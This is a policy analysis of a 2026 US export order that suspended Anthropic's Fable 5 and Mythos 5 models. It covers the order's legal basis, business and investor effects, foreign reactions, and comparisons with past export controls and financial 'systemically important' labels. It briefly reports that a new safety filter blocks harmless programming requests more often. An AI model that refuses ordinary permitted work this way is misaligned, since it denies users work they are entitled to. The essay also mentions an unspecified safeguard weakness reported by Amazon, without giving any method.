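Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns about the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported a weakness in them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but it also sells competing models.

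Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm the next day in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

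In a letter of 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but it left Fable 5 unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

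To reach this outcome, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported weakness in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government computing power for official testing and early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. In the 26 June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick still reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

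### A private letter with a public effect

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and they often precede a public rule. An order covering all foreign nationals worldwide was unprecedented.

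The public learned of this order from Anthropic, which had to explain why its newest products were no longer available. Bloomberg published the letter itself four days later.

Lutnick's letter named the two models but contained no capability threshold, so other developers had no measurement to compare with their own. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department could later publish technical parameters so that developers would know what concerns it.

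Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for an order that also kept a model from civilians in Canada.

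### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export. This rule might well have covered Anthropic's foreign engineers if they worked directly with a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. A customer sends a prompt, Anthropic's computers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer, never the weights.

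Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of this kind was not an export. All three were still on the Commerce Department's website in June. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues by analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The government's best reply is that rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, as Anthropic has often warned. But the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a deemed export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should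 make a model's answers one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, under which a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of what the customer receives, because the customer does receive the answer. But it does not fit Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such items.

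The critics have the better legal argument, but the courts may never decide the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power does not settle the question either, because it requires a licence to supply chips to data centres but not to send a model's answers abroad from them.

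### Recklessness, overreaction or revenge

A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials said the company had known someone might get around the safeguards, released Fable 5 anyway and then dismissed the government's concerns. Another official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

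People close to Anthropic gave a very different account of the same day. They said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. They also denied that its executives were hard to reach or had refused to fix anything. Almost all of these accounts are anonymous, and both sides had an incentive to make the other look unreasonable.

Anthropic objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that it had tested the safeguards with the government before release, and that the weakness was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi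 K2.7, could match the results in Amazon's report.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, but outside experts agreed with its main point. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Its signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100. They argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers. They also wanted access to such models, which their companies could use for defence.

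Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source saying officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Axios reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms firm and that Anthropic had cut off its access without being threatened. The letter's language about military intelligence fits the concern about Chinese access better than it fits a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

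In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He also said the decision had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

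*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that others saw the order as further political punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had led to the supply-chain label in March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this reading by posting that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out one developer.

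A White House official said the two disputes were unrelated, and some of the evidence supports this. The White House had led the effort to improve relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, it lifted the controls within three weeks, and it screened the users of OpenAI's next model too. Mistrust probably made the government quicker to use such a blunt measure, but that does not mean it invented a security concern to punish the company.

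Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, said that Anthropic kept describing its product as a munition: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that the Financial Times analysed statements by Anthropic and its chief executive in 2026 and found that 5 in every 1,000 words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive.

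In 1999, Apple turned an existing rule into a joke about tanks. If Girnus is right, Anthropic's warnings instead came before the restriction and may have helped to cause it. Apple could also keep selling its computer to almost everyone, while Anthropic could not sell the restricted models until the government relented.

### Business customers before and after

The claim that the ban was good publicity appeared quickly. *Did the Fable 5 Ban Just Become Anthropic's Best IPO Marketing Campaign?*, a blog post by the software company Arbisoft, described "the strange advantage of being banned" and suggested that people could take a restriction as a sign that a model is important and capable.

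At least one well-informed observer made that inference. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, published by the expense-management company Ramp, its economist Ara Kharazian called Fable 5 a "model so good its release was briefly blocked by the U.S. government". He reported in the same sentence that businesses weren't using it much.

Ramp's index uses billing data to estimate what share of American businesses pay for each company's AI. The June figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and the August figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The May figures are the June figures minus the changes Ramp reported for June.

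| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | | 39.6% | |
| June (order in force from the 12th to the 30th) | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July (Fable 5 back on sale) | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 |

Anthropic gained customers in June even though its best models were unavailable for most of the month. This is the strongest evidence in these figures for an advertising effect, because customers who came for the company's reputation could still buy Opus 4.8. But the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June also brought publicity, and Anthropic had been gaining on OpenAI for months. Its growth then slowed in July and August, when customers could buy the model the government had restricted.

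A longer comparison would help, but the earlier figures don't seem comparable. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gave Ramp's April figures as 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. If they were comparable, both shares would have jumped by about seven points in one month, which suggests that Ramp changed its method.

Sales of Fable 5 are a more direct test. Every customer had access again from 1 July, so any appeal the label still had could show up in purchases. In its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. The sample leaned towards technology companies, so Kharazian thought use of Fable 5 among ordinary businesses was probably even lower.

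The programmer Simon Willison reproduces Ramp's ranking of Anthropic's models by spending in July. Fable 5 ranked behind Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, two older models that the government had never restricted.

Price is the most likely reason. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by Ramp's shares, businesses also paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as they did on average for Anthropic's other models. Kharazian concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the money to most businesses. Some companies told Ramp they had set cheaper models as the default for all staff.

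The settlement with the government may also have deterred customers. Anthropic admitted that its new filter would block harmless requests more often during routine programming. The 1990s limit on encryption keys had likewise made products worse. Many subscribers also had to buy extra credits to use Fable 5 after 7 July.

A small signal effect could have been outweighed by the price and the filter. Ramp's figures also cover only American businesses and count a company that spends ten dollars the same as one that spends a million. But if the ban had worked as a great advertisement, it should have produced more interest in the banned product than these figures show.

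There was little reason to expect a large effect. Anthropic was already one of the best-known AI companies, and it had been warning about its Mythos models since April. The order also sent a mixed message, since a customer could take it to mean that Fable 5 was extremely capable, that its safeguards were faulty, or that Anthropic's products might become unavailable without warning. The last interpretation would count against Anthropic when a company was deciding what to build its software on.

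### Investors and the planned flotation

The order did not cause the rise in Anthropic's valuation, which came before it. A funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, more than double the February figure. In early June, also before the order, the company filed confidentially to go public. On 1 July, the day access returned, Bove described its private valuation as roughly $1 trillion. This could be the May figure rounded up, so it is not evidence that investors valued the company more highly after the order.

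Financial journalists mainly treated the order as a risk. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that investors had to consider whether the valuation accounted for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told her that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He thought Anthropic was hurting its own future share price by fighting with Washington. Kahn also thought the order could make investors less enthusiastic about the IPO.

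These predictions came within days of the order, when Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded, so there was no public share price to test them against. The commentators who called the ban good marketing were also guessing, and neither side had evidence from investors' decisions.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a securities filing of 2 November that Fortune reported. Growth over the previous quarter slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. The timing does not fit the order as the cause of this slowdown, because the models were unavailable in the last weeks of the second quarter, when growth was fastest, and were on sale for the whole of the third.

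The slowdown is also less dramatic in dollars. The growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the company added about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which would have been hard to repeat in the third.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced price cuts in August. Ramp found that businesses were paying 41% less per token than at the peak in March. Some customers may have moved work away from Anthropic because they feared another shutdown, but the revenue figures cannot separate them from customers who wanted something cheaper. The figures do rule out a surge in sales large enough to keep growth at its earlier pace.

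### Foreign governments and sovereign AI

The order gave an obvious argument to supporters of sovereign AI, meaning models and computing facilities that a country controls itself. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI".

Within two days, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the situation with Mythos and Fable showed what could happen when countries depended too heavily on particular models, according to Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026), a Chinese business news report. He compared the danger to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. Carney wanted more suppliers and some redundancy, but he did not argue that Canada needed a model like Mythos because the United States had found it dangerous.

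Prime Minister Keir Starmer lobbied Washington to restore Britain's access, and his AI adviser, Jade Leung, worked to get Britain onto any future list of approved countries. British officials clearly valued the models, but the country's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview months earlier, so they did not need the export order to learn what it could do.

Reactions in Asia differed. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage, who wanted the country to become "as self-reliant as we can". Kim's company stood to benefit from that policy. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, which would have replaced one American supplier with another.

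Statements like these take little effort, so spending is a better test of whether the order increased rivalry. The spending plans that Yicai reports alongside them came before the order. Britain announced its programme on 8 June, the day before Anthropic released the models. It would reportedly cost £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due to open in 2030. The European Union proposed its package on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software at the start of June. South Korea had chosen the teams for its national models in 2025.

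Plans this large take months or years to prepare. Even if governments later added money, it would be hard to attribute the increase to an 18-day order, because they were already worried about American technology policy. Carney's speech shows that the order became part of the debate, but not that it changed a budget. The most convincing evidence of that would be a budget document that cited the order as a reason for a new or larger programme.

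These leaders' stated motive was fear of losing access, which is a denial effect. The fear outlasted the restriction because the US government could cut off access again. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected companies and governments to explore non-American models until Washington made its criteria clear.

Chinese developers hoped to gain from this uncertainty. On 15 June, the first trading day after the order, Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% in Hong Kong. The company had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and alluded to the order in its publicity, saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal". European satellite makers had similarly advertised products free of American export rules. Investors learned of the new model and the order at almost the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

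Gordon also reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter that week were Chinese, from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there before the order, so this ranking is not evidence that the order helped them. Price explains their popularity better. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

Ramp's data show no sudden switch in the United States either. The share of AI-spending businesses that used model-serving platforms, which offer many open-source and Chinese models, rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. That is about 0.26 points a month before June and 0.3 points a month after. In June, 93% of the businesses on these platforms were also paying Anthropic. However, Ramp's index does not cover foreign customers, who had more reason to leave than American ones.

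### The screening of OpenAI's next model

The order affected another developer before it was lifted. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI announced its next generation of models. It had previewed their capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) describes this as an agreement to let the administration screen users.

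This cooperation was formally voluntary under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which provided for government access up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement. OpenAI could see what might happen to a developer that officials considered uncooperative.

At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Anthropic order therefore influenced developers that had never received a letter, even after Lutnick withdrew it. Members of both parties questioned the approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied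 equally to everyone.

OpenAI might still have limited the first release without the export order, since Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview in April and the June executive order already provided for trusted partners. But the timing and Kessler's remarks make it likely that the threat of a shutdown influenced OpenAI's decision.

The screening also offers a small test of the signal effect. GPT-5.6, apparently the generation that officials had screened, went on general sale in July and sold better to businesses than Fable 5. If official caution had been the main attraction, Fable 5 should have sold better, since the government had banned it outright and news of the ban had spread much further. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 cost about twice as much.

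OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and said it was the best route to making the models widely available within weeks. It did not present the government's interest as a mark of distinction.

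## Where the cases differ, and choices in designating AI models

In the table's last column, "strong" means that documents or a good comparison rule out the main alternative explanations. "Weak" means that an effect is possible but something else explains the pattern at least as well.

| Case | Who gave the label | On sale at home? | Cost of the label | Could rivals find or build a substitute? | Evidence |
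|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS limits | US government | Yes | Usually a ten-day wait; sometimes a licence | Yes, by linking ordinary computers | Signal: none found. Denial: moderate |
| Power Mac G4 and PlayStation 2 | US and Japanese governments | Yes | Very low | Yes, ordinary PCs | Signal: weak |
| Supercomputers refused to India and China | US government | Yes | Lost sales | India: slower machines. China: yes | Signal: none found. Denial: strong for some machines |
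| 40-bit encryption | US government | Yes, at any strength | Weaker products for export | Yes | Signal: moderate, but against American products. Denial: strong |
| Pathogens and satellites | US government | Pathogens: with approval. Satellites: yes | High | Satellites: yes | Attention: strong for one al-Qaeda message. Denial: moderate for satellites |
| AI chips and the Entity List | US government | Yes | Lost Chinese sales; lost supplies | Partly | Signal: none consistent. Denial: strong for chip makers |
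| Training-compute thresholds | Legislatures and the US president | Yes | Reports and safety work | Yes, for some developers | None found |
| Developers' warnings and the Pentagon's label | Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon | Mythos Preview: selected users. Claude: yes | Forgone sales; lost government business | Yes, within months | Signal: weak |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Not for 18 days (Mythos 5: 14 for some) | Shutdown and a stricter filter | Partly | Signal: weak. Denial: weak so far |

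The US government applied most of these labels, and several cases are famous because people believed the label had backfired. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often labels backfire, but readers can still use it to test explanations of when they do.

### When a label helps the seller

A label should help a seller most when customers at home can still buy the product and the duties that come with the label are light. The Power Mac, the PlayStation 2 and AI models above the compute thresholds meet both conditions, but none shows a rise in demand that the label explains. The label also has to be a source of new information for customers, and most of them could test these products or read about them.

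Two cases depart from the pattern in the opposite direction. Claude gained users after the Pentagon's label, which Anthropic said had cost it billions of dollars, and research on anthrax and Ebola grew under heavy regulatory requirements. Neither is good evidence of a signal effect, because sympathy explains much of Claude's early gain and new public money explains most of the growth in research.

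Claude's case suggests that "light duties" combines two burdens, one on the customer and one on the seller. Ordinary users could download the app without penalty, while defence contractors risked offending their own largest customer. Demand should depend on the customer's burden, while the seller's burden matters more for whether a company advertises its label, as Apple did, or tries to get rid of it.

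### When a restriction spurs a rival

A restriction should spur a rival if it cuts off supply and the rival can build a replacement. India's defence laboratory, the builders of Tianhe-2A, the German encryption company Brokat and Huawei all fit this description.

Chinese AI developers fit less well. They know how to build models, but the restrictions cover the chips they need, which may slow their releases. Arabsat and Telesat Canada could still buy American satellites, but delays alone led them to turn to a European maker. Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme when it had no supply to lose and hardly any means of building a weapon.

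A rival's ability to build its own technology is also much easier to see in hindsight. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a good had foreign availability if a restricted country could get it without restriction from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. GAO noted in 1998 that a country's ability to build its own computers did not meet all of these criteria. Officials could therefore correctly conclude that a computer had no foreign availability while a rival was building its own.

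An existing project is a better warning sign. India's Flosolver, China's Sunway processors and Huawei's AI chips all predated the relevant American restrictions. C-DAC, founded after India's long wait for a Cray, comes closest to a new effort, but Flosolver's builders had already shown that parallel computing could work in India. The restrictions mostly brought customers, money or urgency to work that was already under way.

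### The "systemically important" label in finance

Finance offers a test of how much cost matters, because one official label brings both expensive duties and a possible benefit. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to apply the label "systemically important" to companies whose failure could damage the wider economy. Lenders might conclude that the government would rescue such a company, and therefore charge it less interest. They would be inferring the government's intentions, whereas a capability threshold gives people information about a product, but either restriction could make its target more attractive.

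In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators, can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The company must then meet requirements for capital, liquidity and planning for its own failure. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife for this supervision in 2013 and 2014. None of them is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

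GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, shrank until it no longer qualified for designation. In April 2015 GE (2015) announced that it would sell most of the business and work with regulators to end the designation. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) reports that GE Capital had sold about $272 billion of assets since 2012 and cut its short-term borrowing by 86%. The council withdrew the designation in June 2016.

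The label was probably only part of the reason for the sales. GE gave four reasons, including favourable market conditions and the changed business model for large lenders that depend on wholesale borrowing, but did not list the designation. GE Capital had also been shrinking since 2008, five years before it received the label. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from a single company with few close equivalents.

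The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court. The council had designated it in December 2014 by nine votes to one, before the Federal Reserve had set specific standards for insurers, so MetLife could not yet calculate the costs it expected. In January 2016, with the lawsuit still under way, it announced plans to separate from its US retail business. Its chief executive, Steven Kandarian, said the business risked "higher capital requirements that could put it at a significant competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Fortune's *Why MetLife Plans to Split Up* (2016). MetLife's shares rose by 8% in after-hours trading.

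Later that year Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, ordered the council to withdraw the designation. She found that the council had ignored the cost to MetLife and had departed from its own guidance without explaining why. MetLife still went ahead with the separation. Kandarian called the designation "a significant factor" in the plan but said the reasons for separating had not changed, according to Wink Intel's *MetLife CEO*.

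The largest banks could not shed the label so easily, so they are more useful for measuring how investors and lenders reacted. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body, has published a yearly list of global systemically important banks. It scores banks on 12 balance-sheet indicators, and those scoring above 130 normally go on the list and must hold more capital.

Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2014), in *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-To-Fail in Banking*, studied the share prices of the 300 largest banks around 12 announcements. The new rules reduced the value of the banks they covered, but the official naming of those banks offset part of the loss. They attribute this offset to investors' belief that governments would rescue the named banks.

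Announcements of the G-SIB list seem to have become less informative to investors over time. *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020) examined European banks' credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default and cost more when lenders see more risk. Around the first announcements, swap prices moved less for listed banks than for other banks. Later announcements produced no clear pattern, perhaps because the list changed little from year to year.

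Studies covering longer periods disagree about whether listed banks borrowed more cheaply. *To be or not to be a G-SIB* (Schich and Toader, 2016) found that 27 listed banks had more valuable implicit government guarantees than 177 other large banks between 2007 and 2015. But more than half of that period came before the first official list, so the banks' size could explain both the guarantees and the listing.

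Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, tried to separate these causes for 32 European banks from 2008 to 2024. They accounted for each bank's finances, whether its home government was a risky borrower, and the extra debt that listed banks issue to absorb losses, which makes other lenders safer even if nobody expects a rescue. After these adjustments, the global label made no measurable difference to the cost of insuring a bank's debt, but the bank's size relative to its home economy did. If a bank's assets exceeded half its country's GDP, insuring its debt cost at least 30% less than for an otherwise comparable bank.

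Listed American banks fared worse. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates that, adjusted for insolvency risk, their wholesale borrowing costs were roughly 170% higher after the crisis, as creditors came to expect larger losses if one of these banks got into trouble. Other reforms came in the same years, so the label may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not make borrowing cheap.

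The label cost lenders nothing directly, and they had good reason to welcome it, but there is little sign that they lent more cheaply because of it, probably because they already knew which banks were very large. The companies that bore the cost sued, sold businesses or, for some European banks, shrank their balance sheets at year-end to lower their scores. This supports the view that the cost to the seller mostly determines how the seller behaves.

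### Public or confidential designation

If a government designates a frontier model confidentially, it avoids advertising the model to buyers and rivals, and the developer can fix a weakness before attackers hear of it. But a designation is hard to keep secret if it affects customers, as the private letter about Fable 5 did.

The more serious objection is that secrecy weakens accountability, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating developers equally or punishing one they dislike. Collyer recounts that the financial council kept the first two stages of its review of MetLife secret even from the company. MetLife could challenge the council's reasoning in court only because it eventually received it in writing. The government has never published the evaluation behind the Fable 5 order, and it withdrew the order a week after a customer sued.

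A reasonable compromise would be to keep the early review confidential and publish the reasons when a designation takes effect, leaving out details that would help an attacker. When the council released GE Capital, it similarly published its analysis but withheld the company's private data. But Moenninghoff and colleagues conclude that naming the banks removed useful doubt about which ones had government backing. Naming well-known AI models should do little harm of this kind, because customers can judge the models for themselves. The harm would be greater for an obscure developer, or for a model that only a few organisations can test.

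### Naming a model or a capability

Naming a model is quick and makes clear what the order covers, but it singles out one company. The June order covered two Anthropic models, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that several competitors' models could produce the results that had worried officials. Financial companies had a similar complaint about the council's 2012 guidance, because competitors without the label could sell the same products without the extra costs.

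In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed addressing risky activities across the market first, and designating individual companies only if that was not enough (U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*). In July, CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

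For AI, the equivalent would be to name a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and test every developer's models for it. This treats competitors alike and still works when a new model comes out, but it also reveals to hostile groups which abilities officials fear most. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons after American warnings suggests that such information can influence these groups, even though al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction.

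Officials could reduce the risk by describing the capability in general terms and keeping the most revealing test results confidential. But if they are too vague, nobody can judge whether the limit makes sense. GAO complained in 2000 that the government had not clearly explained which security interests it was protecting by controlling computers at various performance levels.

### A plain name or a dramatic one

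A plain name, such as a numbered class, gives companies less to use in an advertisement. The benefit is probably small, because companies can dramatize the designation themselves, as Apple did.

A muted label may also fail to warn people who need to act. A hospital's IT manager could easily ignore a notice about a "class 3 model" and leave a dangerous flaw unpatched. Anthropic's alarming description of Mythos Preview gave software makers a reason to search their code for flaws. But alarm without clear instructions can cause needless fear, as the December cryptography warnings did.

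Officials could give the model a dull legal classification and separately tell hospitals, banks and software maintainers what the danger is and what to do about it. The NSA's December notice came close to this, since it urged faster adoption of the new encryption standards without revealing the weaknesses. Separate warnings take extra work, because officials have to know whom to contact and can easily miss small organisations.

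### Light or heavy duties

Light duties, such as notifying a regulator, give developers little reason to avoid the label and help the government find out which models exist. However, they do little to prevent misuse, and a company can use the label in its marketing in exchange for almost no extra work. Heavy duties can keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, but they give developers more reason to avoid the label. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the export limits, and a developer could keep its reported training compute just below a threshold.

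Fear of giving a company free advertising is a poor reason to impose heavier duties, because the evidence for the advertising effect is weak and the costs of heavy duties are well documented. Duties should depend on the danger. The developer needs better security if the main worry is theft of the model, while limits on access make more sense if the worry is misuse by customers.

The financial council's 2026 proposal includes an "off-ramp", which would give a company and its regulators 180 days to deal with a risk before the council began a full review. The council expects this to spare some companies the costs of designation. Anthropic had to shut down its models before it could negotiate. An off-ramp would have been easier on its customers, but 180 days is too long for AI. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting software flaws at about seven months, so 180 days of talks could use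 up most of the time in which a designation would be useful. Two or three weeks would be more realistic, with limits on the dangerous capability during the talks.

### Scheduled revision

An outdated threshold burdens companies and gives buyers very little information. Officials often waited for industry pressure before they reviewed the MTOPS limits, which a fixed schedule would prevent. The financial council has to review each designation at least once a year, and can lift it by a two-thirds vote that includes its chair. When the council lifted GE Capital's label, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation a "two-way process", according to the U.S. Treasury. The European Commission has not committed to a fixed review schedule for its training-compute threshold, although the threshold is likely to cover many more models within a few years.

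A review can still be poorly done. When the government more than doubled the computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, it relied mainly on how widely available such computers were, and GAO called for more thorough analysis. Politics can also affect reviews. Sullivan & Cromwell observed that the financial council's guidance has changed with successive administrations. The 2026 proposal would put the council's methods of analysis into an appendix to its regulations, so the council would have to ask for public comment before changing them.

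AI regulators could do the same with the method for setting a threshold, and update the number every six months. One drawback is that developers may delay a model if they expect the threshold to rise soon. Another is that barred buyers would know roughly when they could get a restricted model.

### Access for allies

If allied governments and companies keep their access, they have less reason to buy or build a substitute. But the formal right to buy is not enough. American satellite makers lost customers in friendly countries because of delays. The Fable 5 order excluded all foreigners, which gave allies a much stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

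The main drawback is that each additional user gives thieves and smugglers another opportunity. Restricted AI chips have reached China through countries that could buy them legally, and Anthropic reportedly had to cut off a foreign telecoms firm's access to Mythos. A list of trusted countries can also offend those left off it. The 1996 computer rules, for example, put India and Israel in the same tier as China and Russia.

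Governments could agree on exemptions before an emergency, with security requirements for the organisations that receive access. Developers would also need a reliable way to check who is using a model, which Anthropic did not have in June. Supervised access, like India's use of its Cray, gives the supplier some control that it would lose if an ally built its own system.
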